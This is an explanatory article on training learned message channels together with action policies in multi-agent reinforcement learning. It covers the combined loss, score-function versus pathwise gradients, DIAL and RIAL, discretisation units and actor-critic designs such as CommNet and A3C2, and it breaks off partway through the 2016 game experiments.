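# Training Communication and Action Together in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

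## What does it mean to train messages and actions with one loss?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies groups of decision-makers, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent is usually a neural network that takes in observations and outputs actions, and training adjusts its weights to make actions that led to high reward more likely. Often no agent observes enough to act well alone. Researchers then add a message channel, which passes one agent's output to another as input, and let training determine what the messages contain. The agent that sends a message is the speaker and the agent that receives it is the listener, though one agent may be both. The part of the network that produces messages is the communication module. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces research on such channels from reinforcement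 learning through emergent language to large language models.

The simplest way to train a communication module is to treat the message as another output of the agent and train it together with the action policy, using a single loss (the number that training reduces) based only on task reward. This is usually called joint training, but "joint" covers several separate design choices, which are easier to tell apart once the loss is written out.

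### Partial views and a common reward

The standard model of the setting is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines it as a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and everyone's actions, a reward function, the observations each agent can receive and their probabilities, a horizon (the number of steps until the end) and a discount factor γ, which makes later reward count for less. Each agent sees only its own observations, not the state itself, and all agents choose their actions at the same time. They all receive the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense.

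Amato notes that solving a Dec-POMDP optimally takes essentially doubly exponential computation in the worst case, whereas finding the best joint plan for a fully observed problem takes computation polynomial in the size of the system. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation can also be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Practical methods therefore use networks with some memory and improve policies gradually towards only a local optimum.

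*A survey of multi-agent deep reinforcement learning with communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2024) models communication either by treating sending a message as another kind of action or by adding a set of possible messages to the model. If agents could exchange messages quickly, without error and without penalty, they could pool everything they see and behave like one central controller. Most experiments allow much less communication. In the foraging game from *From Grunts to Grammar* (Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues, 2025), two agents move on a five-by-five grid, and each sees only the three-by-three patch around itself. The grid contains two items with different scores, and each agent learns the score of only one. Both agents must pick up the better item at the same moment to earn +1, plus a bonus for speed; otherwise both get −1. At each step an agent may send one of four symbols,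 which its partner reads a step later.

A much smaller game, called the one-bit game here, is enough to show the mechanics. The speaker sees a bit s, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. The listener sees only the speaker's message m and picks an action a, also 0 or 1. Both receive a reward of 1 if a = s and 0 otherwise. If the messages carry no information, the pair wins half the time whatever the listener does. The pair wins every time if the speaker names the bit and the listener copies it, or if the speaker names the opposite bit and the listener inverts it. Each of these arrangements is a protocol, meaning a mapping from what speakers see to what they send, together with how listeners respond. The rules don't favour either protocol.

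### From reward to gradient

A policy is the rule by which an agent acts. Here it is a probability distribution, π(a | h), the chance that the agent picks action a after history h. The return is the reward over an episode, with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Training looks for network weights that make the expected return, J, as large as possible. The trouble is that the environment hands out rewards without derivatives, so nobody can compute directly how the reward would change if a weight moved a little. The policy gradient gets round this:

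∇J = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π(a | h) ]

In this formula, ∇ log π(a | h) is the direction to move the weights to make action a more likely, Q(h, a) is the expected return after taking it, and E is the average over what the agents actually do. After an agent tries an action, training moves the weights in that action's direction, in proportion to the return that followed. REINFORCE, an early and still popular algorithm of this family, uses the sampled return in place of Q.

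In the one-bit game that rule works, but wastefully. It reinforces every success, lucky guesses included, and learns nothing at all from failures, because a return of zero gives a push of zero. A critic repairs this. The critic is a further network output, V(h), which predicts the return from history h, and the advantage is the difference between outcome and forecast:

A(h, a) = Q(h, a) − V(h)

If the critic predicts 0.5, a correct answer has an advantage of +0.5 and a wrong one −0.5, so both now contribute to the update. Subtracting the prediction changes the noise in the update but does not bias it. The probabilities of all actions sum to one, so ∇ log π averages to zero under the policy, and any quantity that does not depend on the action drops out of the expected gradient. In longer tasks Q is unknown, and the common estimate of the advantage is the temporal-difference error, r + γV(h′)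 − V(h), where r is the reward just received, V is the critic's prediction, and h and h′ are the histories before and after the step. The policy is called the actor, which gives the method the name "actor-critic".

One more ingredient is the entropy of the policy:

H(π) = −Σ π(a | h) log π(a | h), summed over actions

Entropy is zero when the agent always chooses the same action. With two actions, it peaks at log 2, about 0.69, when both are equally likely. A small entropy bonus keeps the agent from settling on one action before it has tried the others.

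With several agents, the designer must also decide what information the critic receives. In Amato's basic scheme, one critic receives the histories of all the agents, while each actor receives only its own. After training, the actors run without the critic. This is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents may share information and gradients while they learn, but afterwards act on their own observations and the messages they receive. Amato remarks that, as far as he knows, nobody has formally defined the idea, and he takes it to include anything available during learning that is missing at execution. The foraging agents of Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues don't use centralised training. Each has its own critic and treats its partner as part of the environment. Because the partner is also learning, that environment keeps changing.

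### The combined loss

For a single agent, Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adds these pieces into one loss: a policy term, plus a weighted value term, minus a weighted entropy term. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, write out the corresponding sum for an agent that both speaks and acts. With the signs set so that training minimises the total, it reads:

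L = L_act + λ_c L_msg + λ_v L_val − λ_ent (H_act + H_msg)

The action policy term is L_act = −log π(a | o) · (r − V), where o is the agent's observation, including incoming messages, and r − V is the advantage in a one-round game. Reducing this term makes actions more likely if their reward r was above the forecast V and less likely if it was below.

The message policy term has the same form, L_msg = −log φ(m | o) · (r − V), where φ is a second distribution, over messages instead of actions. The agent draws a symbol from φ, sends it, and later receives a reward that makes that choice more or less likely. Lowe and colleagues let V in this term use only what the agent knew when it sent the message. The weight λ_c sets how strongly the reward affects messages compared with actions, and at λ_c = 0 the reward has no effect on messages.

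The value term, L_val = (r − V)², trains the critic's prediction V to match r. The last two terms are the entropies of the action and message distributions, subtracted so that higher entropy lowers the loss.

Suppose s = 1 in the one-bit game. The speaker sends symbol 1, which had probability 0.7, and the listener answers 1, which had probability 0.6. The reward is 1, and their shared critic had predicted 0.5. The action term is 0.5 × 0.51 ≈ 0.26, the message term is 0.5 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18, and the value term is 0.25. The entropies are 0.67 for the listener and 0.61 for the speaker. With λ_c and λ_v at 1 and λ_ent at 0.01, the total loss is about 0.67. If the listener had answered 0 instead, the result would have been worse but the loss would have been lower, at about −0.40, so the size of the loss doesn't measure how well the pair plays. Training uses only the gradient of the loss, and a gradient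 descent step makes both agents' choices more likely after a success and less likely after a failure.

The advantage in the policy terms must be treated as a constant, so that no gradient flows through it into the critic. Otherwise the critic could reduce the policy terms by predicting higher rewards, even if those predictions were wrong. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, take the same precaution in their message term. Their loss is also a weighted sum, but in place of Lowe and colleagues' action term it has a prediction loss, computed before and after the agents exchange messages. The weights are the same as in the worked case, with 1 for prediction, value and message, and 0.01 for entropy.

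Papers differ in the algorithm they use to train agents on the summed loss. Lowe and colleagues use REINFORCE with a learned value function in their main experiments, and an actor-critic algorithm when the game runs over several rounds. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an actor-critic method that limits how far one update can move a policy. Their loss sums an action term, a message term and an entropy term, with the same advantage estimate weighting the action and message terms.

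Other designs have no message policy term at all. In these the message is an internal activation, a vector of real numbers that the speaker's network computes and the listener's network takes as input. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts this in one line, in which a single policy maps an agent's observation and the others' last messages to an action and a new message:

(aₜ, mₜ) = π(oₜ, messages from the others at t − 1)

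The vector m is computed, without any sampling, so it has no probability, and there is no log φ for an advantage to weight. The loss shrinks to

L = L_act + λ_v L_val − λ_ent H_act

and reward trains the message only because the message is a stage in computing the listener's action. In the one-bit game the speaker would send some real number f(s), and the listener's error would have to travel back through the channel to adjust f. Cut that path, and a loss of this shape no longer teaches the speaker anything about what to send. Some other objective must then do the work. *Learning Multi-Agent Communication with Contrastive Learning* (2023) has ordinary policy and value losses of this kind, in which incoming messages merely extend the observation, and adds a contrastive objective for the messages.

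### Four meanings of "joint"

A claim that some system trains communication and action jointly can refer to any of these:

- The same reward: one number scores every agent, and scores what they send as well as what they do.
- The same summed loss: a message term and an action term stand in one expression, and one optimiser minimises it.
- Shared layers: inside an agent, the message output and the action output read the same hidden features.
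- Crossing gradients: the listener's error passes back through the channel and changes the speaker's weights.

A summed loss, shared layers and a common reward don't always occur together. Lowe and colleagues use matrix games, small games in which a payoff table fixes the rewards. Their two agents are trained with a summed loss and shared layers but have no common reward, because their payoffs differ and their interests partly conflict. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (2025), the speaker and listener play one game for a common reward, but each has its own actor, critic and entropy losses.

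| System | Same reward for all agents | Message and action terms in one sum | Shared layers inside an agent | Gradients cross between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matrix games, standard network | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matrix games, separate networks | No | Yes, but with little effect | No | No |
| *Implicit Repair* speaker and listener | Yes | No | No | No |
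| CommNet | Yes | No message term | Yes | Yes |

CommNet, an early design from 2016, is the clearest example of messages as activations. According to *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022), CommNet's messages are hidden layers of the network, and each agent receives the average of the other agents' messages.

Lowe and colleagues ran the version in the separate-network row as a comparison. Its message and action networks share no weights, so the gradient for the message weights comes only from the message terms. Two losses would produce the same updates as one, apart from the size of the steps. Summing the losses matters when the message and action terms affect the same weights. In an agent with shared layers, training for action changes the features that the message output depends on, even when λ_c is zero.

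A single summed loss can still train messages and actions on different signals. In *Scalable Communication for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Transformer-Based Email Mechanism* (2023), the actor's loss combines an action term, a message term and an entropy term, but the message term measures how far a message changes other agents' choices and does not include task reward. Agents can also pass gradients to one another without any reward, as the language-model agents in *Learning to Communicate* (2026) do under a supervised loss on the correct answer.

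Parameter sharing is another related method, in which all agents run copies of the same network, so every agent's experience updates one set of weights. This makes learning more efficient, but it does not mean that the listener's error has passed through a message.

### Where the main methods fall

The 2024 survey by Zhu and colleagues sorts 41 models by how they learn to communicate. Twenty-four use gradients that flow between agents. Nine use reinforcement learning for the messages or for the decision to send them, five use supervised labels, and five add a regulariser, such as a penalty on redundant information or an autoencoder that compresses observations. Two models appear in two categories, so the counts add up to 43.

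The 24 differentiable models have crossing gradients by definition, and most need no message policy term. DIAL, which learns messages and policy as a unit, belongs in this group. The combined loss with λ_c belongs with the nine reinforced models, as does RIAL, which learns discrete messages by reinforcement. DIAL and RIAL both date from 2016 and learn action values instead of an actor and a critic, so the loss above fits them only by analogy. "Reinforced" is a looser category than joint training, because it includes models with rewards that the designers made up, such as a reward for influencing the receiver, and models in which reward trains the decision whether to speak. Supervised and regularised models use an objective other than task reward, sometimes added to the policy loss.

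Of the 41 models in the survey, 31 use centralised training with decentralised execution, and 23 of those share parameters across agents. The other ten train each agent independently, as the foraging agents do. General conclusions about learned communication therefore rest mostly on systems whose agents got a good deal of help from one another during training, which independent learners would not get.

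A more recent overview, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026), instead compares 29 publications by how communication is structured: messages from every agent to every other, attention that weights incoming messages, graphs that restrict which agents receive messages from which others, hierarchies of roles, and implicit signals through the actions themselves. Except for implicit signals, which have no separate message to include in a loss, these structures don't determine how messages are trained. For example, an attention layer can be part of a network in which gradients pass between agents or one that trains sampled symbols by reinforcement. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) covers both structure and training in its short history of the field. Early work trained message passing together with the policy, later work added attention and graphs to cut unnecessary traffic,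 and newer methods use self-supervised and contrastive objectives to keep the meaning of messages stable.

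## How does the loss reach the message?

A loss trains a message only if some calculation connects the two. In the summed loss above, the message policy term connects them directly. CommNet has no such term, and its speakers learn from gradients passed back through the channel. A critic that takes messages as input provides a third connection. All three start from the same task reward, but they compute different quantities, and not all of them estimate how changing the message would change the team's return.

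### The message as a sampled action

In the score-function route, the speaker draws its message from a distribution φ(m | s), where s is what it sees, and training makes that message more or less likely according to the reward that follows. For a one-round game the expected return is

J = E[ Σ φ(m | s) Q(s, m) ], summed over messages m

Here Q(s, m) is the average reward after the speaker sees s and sends m, given how the listener currently behaves. Only φ depends on the speaker's weights, and calculus gives ∇φ = φ ∇ log φ, so for those weights

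∇J = E[ (r − b) ∇ log φ(m | s) ]

where r is the reward and b is a baseline, usually the critic's forecast. This is the ordinary policy gradient with a message in place of an action. The name comes from statistics, where ∇ log φ is the score function.

The formula does not require differentiating through the channel or the listener, so the message can be a bit or a word, the listener can be a black box, and the agents need not share gradients. The estimate is unbiased as long as r includes all the later reward and b does not depend on the message. It is easy to break the second condition by using a critic that takes the message as input. Such a critic predicts more reward after a good message than after a bad one, so subtracting its prediction removes the difference that the speaker should learn from. This is why the forecast in the matrix games used only what the agent knew before sending.

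In the one-bit game, suppose the listener answers 1 with probability 0.6 after symbol 1 and 0.5 after symbol 0. When s = 1, the speaker's expected reward is 0.6 for sending symbol 1 and 0.5 for sending symbol 0, and it can learn only from this difference of 0.1. If the listener answers 1 with the same probability after either symbol, the difference is zero, and so is the speaker's expected update.

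*Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) introduced reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the best-known early version of this route, along with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL). Both use Q-learning and so have no term in log φ. A Q-learning agent estimates the return of each option and usually takes the option with the highest estimate. It trains by reducing the squared gap between its estimate and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted best estimate at the next step. RIAL belongs with the score-function methods because its speaker also picks a message and gets only reward as feedback.

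A RIAL agent is a recurrent network with two sets of outputs, one estimating the value of each action and the other the value of each message. With 4 actions and 16 messages, it needs 20 outputs instead of the 64 needed to value every action–message pair. The agent picks the highest-valued option from each set, or a random one 5% of the time. Foerster and colleagues found it essential to change standard Q-learning in two ways. They turned off experience replay, the reuse of old episodes, because the other agents' behavior has changed since those episodes, and they gave each agent its own last action and message as input. No gradient passes between agents, whether each agent learns its own network or all agents share one.

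### The listener's error, passed back

Now let the speaker compute a real-valued message m = f(s), without sampling, and let the listener draw its action from π(a | o, m), where o is the listener's own observation. Taken together, the two agents are one policy with a peculiar wiring. It receives s and o, and picks action a with probability

π_team(a | s, o) = π(a | o, f(s))

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, take this view of CommNet. If every agent receives the same reward, they argue, it makes no difference whether each has its own controller or all are pieces of one larger controller. The policy gradient then applies to the pair as it would to a single agent:

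∇J = E[ A ∇ log π(a | o, f(s)) ]

Here A is the advantage of the listener's action. For the speaker's weights θ, the chain rule splits this into three factors:

∇J = E[ A × ∂ log π(a | o, m)/∂m × ∂f(s)/∂θ ]

The middle factor measures how a small change in the message would have changed the probability of the action the listener took. The last factor measures how a small change in the speaker's weights would have changed the message. So the speaker receives the listener's advantage times the derivative of log π(a | o, m) with respect to m, passed back through the channel. This pathwise gradient has one entry for each number in the message, whereas a speaker trained by reinforcement gets a single reward for the whole message.

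The one-bit game shows the value of the extra information. In this example, the listener answers 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−0.5m)), so a higher m makes that answer slightly more likely. The speaker sees s = 1 and sends m = 0.2, which makes p about 0.52, and the critic forecasts 0.5.

- If the listener answers 1, the advantage is +0.5 and the derivative of log π is 0.5 × (1 − p) ≈ 0.24, so the push on m is about +0.12.
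- If the listener answers 0, the advantage is −0.5 and the derivative is −0.5 × p ≈ −0.26, so the push on m is about +0.13.

Both outcomes raise m, as they should, because a higher m makes the correct answer more likely. The average push is about 0.125, which equals the slope of p, the chance of winning when s = 1. If the listener treated low numbers as 1, the derivatives would change sign and the speaker would learn to send low numbers. If the listener ignored m, every derivative would be zero.

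This is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the team's return only if the listener sampled its action from the same policy, given the same message, that training then differentiates. The advantage must also be computed from the common return. If each listener is scored on its own reward, the speaker learns to increase those individual rewards rather than the team's total. The critic's forecast may depend on the message m here, because m is now a fixed function of what the speaker saw, but it may not depend on the listener's action. Random noise on the channel doesn't bias the gradient if the noise distribution doesn't depend on the weights.

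The gradient must also include every path from the message to the reward. If there are several listeners, their contributions are added together. If a listener passes on what it heard, the error must also propagate back through the second message. If the reward penalizes sending messages, or the environment responds to them directly, the gradient needs a separate term for the part of the reward that doesn't go through a listener's action. An actor-critic estimate that relies on the critic for later reward includes the critic's errors, as it would with one agent. An entropy bonus also pushes the speaker towards messages that make the listener's choice of action more random.

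DIAL sends errors back in this way, but the errors come from Q-learning. Each agent's network outputs action values and a real-valued message. The message bypasses the action selector and goes into the other agents' networks at the next step. After an episode, training works backwards through time. For each message, it sums the derivatives of the listeners' squared errors at the next step with respect to that message. It also adds the message's effect on the messages the listeners then send, multiplied by the gradients already computed for those messages. Training then backpropagates the total through the speaker's network to update its weights.

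DIAL's messages therefore directly reduce the listener's prediction error. They improve the team's reward only indirectly, because a Q-learning agent uses its predictions to choose actions. With an actor-critic listener, prediction error and the shortfall in reward each affect the message separately, as the section on critics below describes.

### A game in which the rewards cancel

DIAL learned faster than RIAL in most of the experiments, and RIAL failed to learn one of the games at all. Foerster and colleagues explain part of the difference with a game small enough to work by hand. Agent 1 sees a random digit s1 and agent 2 sees a random digit s2, both 0 or 1. Agent 1 sends one bit. Agent 2 then picks an action a2, also 0 or 1 here, and the reward is

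r = (−1)^(s1 + s2 + a2)

which is +1 if the three numbers add up to an even number and −1 if they don't. Agent 2 could win every round if it knew s1.

Before a protocol exists, agent 2's action does not depend on what agent 1 sees (s1). For any given s1 and message, half the rewards across the possible values of s2 and a2 are +1 and half are −1, so the average reward is zero for either message. Agent 1's estimate of each message's value is also zero, so its expected error is zero and RIAL gets no learning signal on average.

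In DIAL the update for the message multiplies the listener's error by the slope of the listener's value estimate, ∂Q(s2, m, a2)/∂m. The reward still changes sign from one case to the next, but the slope can change sign with it. Suppose agent 2's estimates are all close to zero and respond slightly to the message, with slopes of 0.1 in one direction or the other. If s1 = 0, the four equally likely cases might look like this:

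| s2 | a2 | Reward | Slope of Q in m | Push on m (reward × slope) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 1 | +1 | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The rewards average zero and the pushes average +0.1. If s1 = 1, all four rewards change sign and every push becomes −0.1. Agent 1 therefore starts to send higher numbers for 0 and lower numbers for 1. Once the messages differ, agent 2 can learn from the difference. Its slopes then grow, which makes the pushes larger.

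If the slopes are zero, no gradient reaches the message. The listener's response to the message also has to vary with its own digit and action. With a slope of +0.1 in all four rows, the pushes would be +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, and would cancel as the rewards do. A freshly initialised network will nearly always have a trace of the right pattern, and the sign of that trace only determines which of two opposite codes develops. A listener that has already learned to ignore the channel may have no trace left.

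For an actor-critic pair, the same table holds if the fourth column contains slopes of log π and the two actions are about equally likely. The comparison with a reinforced speaker changes, however. If agent 2's action probabilities already depend slightly on the message, one message is slightly better than the other, and the speaker's expected error is no longer zero. With the slopes above and s1 = 0, the average reward would be about +0.1 for sending m = +1 and about −0.1 for m = −1. The score-function and pathwise routes then agree on the direction. The reinforced speaker has to infer that direction from rewards of +1 and −1, and it needs around 200 tries of each message before the difference in average reward is twice its standard error, whereas every row of the table gives the right direction immediately.

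In the DIAL paper, the speaker's learning signal is exactly zero when the listener's actions don't respond to the message at all. This can easily happen with Q-learners even after their value estimates have begun to respond, because a small change in the estimates seldom changes which action has the highest value. In actor-critic training, small changes do shift the action probabilities, so the main argument for the pathwise gradient is that it is less noisy.

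### Getting a gradient past a symbol

Many channels carry only discrete symbols. A hard threshold that turns a number into a bit has a derivative of zero everywhere except at the threshold itself, where it is infinite, so no useful error gets back across it. DIAL's solution is a small unit on the channel, which Foerster and colleagues call the discretise/regularise unit, or DRU. During training it adds Gaussian noise to the speaker's output and squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

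m̂ = logistic(m + noise)

When the trained agents are in use, it sends 1 if m is above zero and 0 otherwise.

Without the noise, a speaker could encode three facts as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a listener could learn to tell them apart. The threshold would then turn all three into 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 2, the setting in most of the experiments, makes such small differences useless. When the noise is within one standard deviation, an output of 0 comes through as anything from about 0.12 to 0.88, whereas an output of 6 comes through between 0.98 and 1. Speakers that need to be understood therefore learn to send large positive or negative numbers, which remain distinct after the threshold. Foerster and colleagues calculate that at noise levels above 2 a listener can reliably distinguish only two values, so the channel carries one bit. In a riddle game in which the agents share a light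 switch, messages clustered in the middle of the range when trained without noise and split into two groups when trained with it.

Training with soft values has two drawbacks. The slope of the logistic function is 0.25 when the speaker's output is 0 but about 0.0025 when it is 6, so a speaker that strongly favors one symbol receives very little gradient to change that choice. The listener also trains on soft values that it will never receive in use.

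Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compare this unit with four alternatives. The straight-through estimator sends a hard bit from the start, and in the backward pass uses the derivative of the identity function, which is 1, as if the threshold weren't there. The Gumbel-softmax method treats the speaker's output as probabilities for the possible symbols. Adding a particular kind of random noise, Gumbel noise, to the logarithm of each probability and taking the largest gives an exact random draw. The method replaces "take the largest" with a softmax:

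m̂ = softmax( (log p + g) / τ )

where p stands for the probabilities, g is the Gumbel noise and τ is a temperature. At low temperatures the result is nearly a pure symbol. At high temperatures it approaches an even blend of them all. The other two methods are straight-through versions of the noisy unit and of Gumbel-softmax, which send hard symbols and borrow the derivative of the soft version.

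| Method | What the listener receives in training | Derivative in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
| DRU | Soft value, after noise | Of the same soft function |
| Straight-through estimator | Hard bit | Of the identity |
| Gumbel-softmax | Soft random draw | Of the same soft function |
| Straight-through DRU | Hard bit, after noise | Of the noisy logistic |
| Straight-through Gumbel-softmax | Hard random draw | Of the soft draw |

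None of these methods gives an unbiased gradient for the team that will eventually use the channel. The soft methods differentiate the channel used in training, which the designer later replaces with a different one. The straight-through methods train the listener on real symbols but differentiate a different function from the one that produced them. Experiments vary on which error matters less. *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that the plain straight-through estimator and plain Gumbel-softmax were sometimes the best choice but failed completely in other environments, while the other three methods were more consistent. In the 2023 tests, the straight-through DRU was at or near the top in every environment and was the only method that never failed. Vanneste and colleagues attribute its advantage over the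 original DRU to the listener, which starts learning to read real bits immediately.

Some systems described as differentiable have no pathwise gradient from listener to speaker. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) trains one such model with PPO, using a single end-to-end loss for the whole network. The speaker sends the symbol with the highest score, and the gradient stops at that choice. To compensate, each agent's action policy also takes the agent's own symbol scores as input. According to the model's equations, the layer that produces messages therefore learns only from the sender's own action loss, and its gradient has no term for how useful the symbol was to a listener. Even so, agents with discrete messages far outperformed agents with none in a predator–prey game, presumably because the scores that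 help a predator choose its own move also describe what it sees, which is information the other predators lack.

### Critics that read messages

If the critic takes messages as input, the value loss (R − V)², where R is the observed return, has a derivative with respect to the message. A gradient step moves m by an amount proportional to

(R − V) × ∂V/∂m

so that the forecast moves towards what happened. The speaker learns to send whatever makes the return easier to predict, which is a different aim from making the return higher.

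The two aims can help each other. Suppose the listener in the one-bit game ignores the channel and answers 1 in 60% of rounds. The pair wins 60% of the time when s = 1 and 40% when s = 0. Without the message, the critic's best prediction is 0.5, with a mean squared error of 0.25. If the message reveals s, the critic can predict 0.6 or 0.4, and the error falls to 0.24. The value loss therefore weakly trains the speaker to reveal s even while the policy gradient through the listener is zero, and the listener may later start to use the message. If the listener answers 1 in exactly half the rounds, however, the expected reward is the same for both values of s, and the value loss doesn't train the speaker to reveal s either.

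The value loss and the policy loss can also conflict. A speaker who sees that a round is already lost can improve the forecast by saying so, even though no action would change the result. On a narrow channel, that message takes up room that could have carried information the listener could act on. In single-agent training, the weight λ_v mostly affects how fast the critic learns, but here it also affects how much messages serve prediction rather than action.

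A critic can also take over the listener's part in the gradient. If a critic Q takes the message as one of its inputs, as it would an action, the speaker can follow the slope of the critic directly:

∇J ≈ E[ ∂Q/∂m × ∂f(s)/∂θ ]

MADDPG, the method of *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), uses centralised training with decentralised execution. Vanneste and colleagues class it separately from DIAL because the correction to a message comes from the critic rather than from the agents who received it. That correction is only as accurate as the critic's gradient with respect to the message. A critic can predict the return correctly for every message in its training data and still be wrong about how a slightly different message would change the return.

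A critic can train the speaker without differentiating the channel. In *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning*, Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2020) sample binary messages and score each possible message by averaging the critic's action values over the actions the listeners would take on receiving it. The speaker then updates by the score-function rule, using this score instead of the raw reward.

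### Designs that followed

CommNet is the pathwise route with almost nothing added. Each agent j turns its observation into a hidden vector h, and then the team runs through a fixed number of communication steps before anyone acts:

h_j(next) = f( h_j, c_j ), where c_j is the average of the other agents' h

After the last step, each agent draws an action from its own output. Everything before that draw is one differentiable network, so any loss on the actions also trains the messages. Sukhbaatar and colleagues show this with a game in which five agents, drawn from a pool of 500 and each knowing only its own number, must all pull different levers. CommNet agents pulled 99% of the levers when trained on correct answers and 94% when trained on reward alone. Agents without a communication channel pulled 59% under either kind of training.

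CommNet requires agents to exchange messages several times per action and assumes that every message arrives intact. Simões, Lau and Reis object to both requirements in *Multi Agent Deep Learning with Cooperative Communication*, arguing that several exchanges per action are unrealistic because agents in most environments act at least as often as they can send. CommNet averages incoming messages so that the team can grow or shrink, so their further complaint that it can't handle a changing number of agents is harder to accept.

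Actor-critic versions with separate agents came soon after. *ACCNet* (Mao, Gong and colleagues, 2017) tested two placements of the channel. In AC-CNet, the actors communicate. Each agent encodes its observation into a message, a coordinator combines the messages, and each agent acts on its own observation plus the signal the coordinator returns. The actors' gradients flow back into the coordinator during training, so this is the pathwise route. In A-CCNet, the critics communicate, and their messages can include actions as well as observations. The actors learn from the critics' better forecasts and act without the channel once training ends.

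A-CCNet, in which the critics communicate, did much better than AC-CNet. In a task where agents split internet traffic between paths, with two pairs of routers, 43% of AC-CNet's runs converged, compared with about 66% without communication and 90% for A-CCNet. On a larger network, none of AC-CNet's runs converged, compared with 10% without communication and about half for A-CCNet. In a traffic-junction game, after the longer of two training periods, AC-CNet failed 14% of the time, compared with 18% without communication and 5% for the better A-CCNet variant. Mao and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic having the other agents' actions as well as their observations, which makes its environment steadier while their policies change.

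That is good evidence for informed critics but little evidence about protocols, because A-CCNet's agents have no protocol when they act. It does show that a correct gradient path from listener to speaker does not guarantee better training. In the routing task, adding such a path made training less reliable than leaving the channel out.

A3C2, proposed by Simões and colleagues, and its extension A3C3 are the plainest actor-critic examples of the pathwise route. Both build on A3C, an actor-critic algorithm that runs many copies of the environment in parallel to update shared networks. An A3C2 agent has three networks. The actor takes in the observation and the incoming messages, the critic takes in only the observation, and the communication network produces a message that arrives one step later. Each agent's actor loss is the action policy term of the combined loss, with its entropy bonus.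 Training differentiates this loss with respect to each received message and passes the gradient to the sender's communication network as its error. The value loss sends no gradient through the messages because the critic doesn't take them as input.

When a message has several receivers, A3C2 can sum or average their errors. Simões and colleagues warn that sums can produce very large updates, and describe averages as safer but slower. The gradient of the team's return requires a sum. If every message has the same number of receivers, averaging just shortens the step, but otherwise it also gives too little weight to messages with many receivers. A3C2 also passes errors back over only a single exchange. This is enough when messages depend only on what the sender sees, but when agents relay what they have heard, it omits a part of the gradient that DIAL's backward pass includes.

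A3C3 gives the critic a centralised observation during training. According to Vanneste and colleagues' paper on counterfactual reasoning, the communication network still learns from the gradients of the receiving actors. A3C3 therefore combines the better-informed forecasts that helped A-CCNet with a channel that the agents keep. The 2023 comparison of discretisation methods introduced COMA-DIAL, which similarly joins DIAL's channel to a central critic that compares each agent's action with the alternatives open to it. COMA-DIAL also adds a scaled learning rate for the actor and an explicit exploration strategy.

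Recent designs often pass gradients from both the policy and the critic back to the message encoder. Zhu, Dastani and Wang (2025), in *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-Task Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, train one encoder across several tasks and feed its messages to the policies and the critics. The encoder therefore learns to produce messages that improve the listeners' actions and help the critics predict the return.

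## What does end-to-end training gain?

The case for training messages and actions together on task reward rests on four claims: messages come to carry whatever information the task needs, nobody has to design a protocol, the listener's gradient gives the speaker more information than a single reward number can, and training adapts the messages to a noisy or slow channel. Experiments support each claim to some degree, but the support is weaker when the comparison is with a well-trained team that doesn't communicate, or with one whose agents share all their observations.

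### Three games from 2016

Foerster and colleagues tested DIAL and RIAL on three games. Both methods used the same network architecture, but the speaker learned from the listener's gradient in DIAL and from reward alone in RIAL. They ran each method with one network shared by all agents and again with a separate network for each agent. The baseline agents shared a network but had no communication channel.

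In the switch riddle, a warden picks one prisoner at random each day and takes them to a room with a light switch. The visitor sees the switch, may flip it, and may announce that every prisoner has been in the room. A correct announcement earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns −1, and a game without an announcement earns 0. The switch is a one-bit message to the next visitor.

With three prisoners, both versions of both methods learned an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes and clearly beat the baseline. DIAL with a shared network reached an optimal policy fastest. Foerster and colleagues then extracted its protocol. A prisoner who enters after day two needs to know only whether one or two prisoners have been there before, and the agents learned to encode this in the switch's two positions without being told to count visitors.

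The four-prisoner game is much harder. It lasts up to ten days, and by the paper's formula a single agent has 4^88,572 possible policies. DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than the team without a channel. DIAL with separate networks did about as well as RIAL with a shared one, so in this game sharing a network helped roughly as much as passing gradients.

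Colour-digit MNIST tests whether a narrow channel ends up carrying the more valuable of two facts. Each of two agents sees an image of a handwritten digit in red or green, sends one bit, and then picks a binary action a. Its reward is

r = 2(−1)^(a + own colour + partner's digit) + (−1)^(a + own digit + partner's colour)

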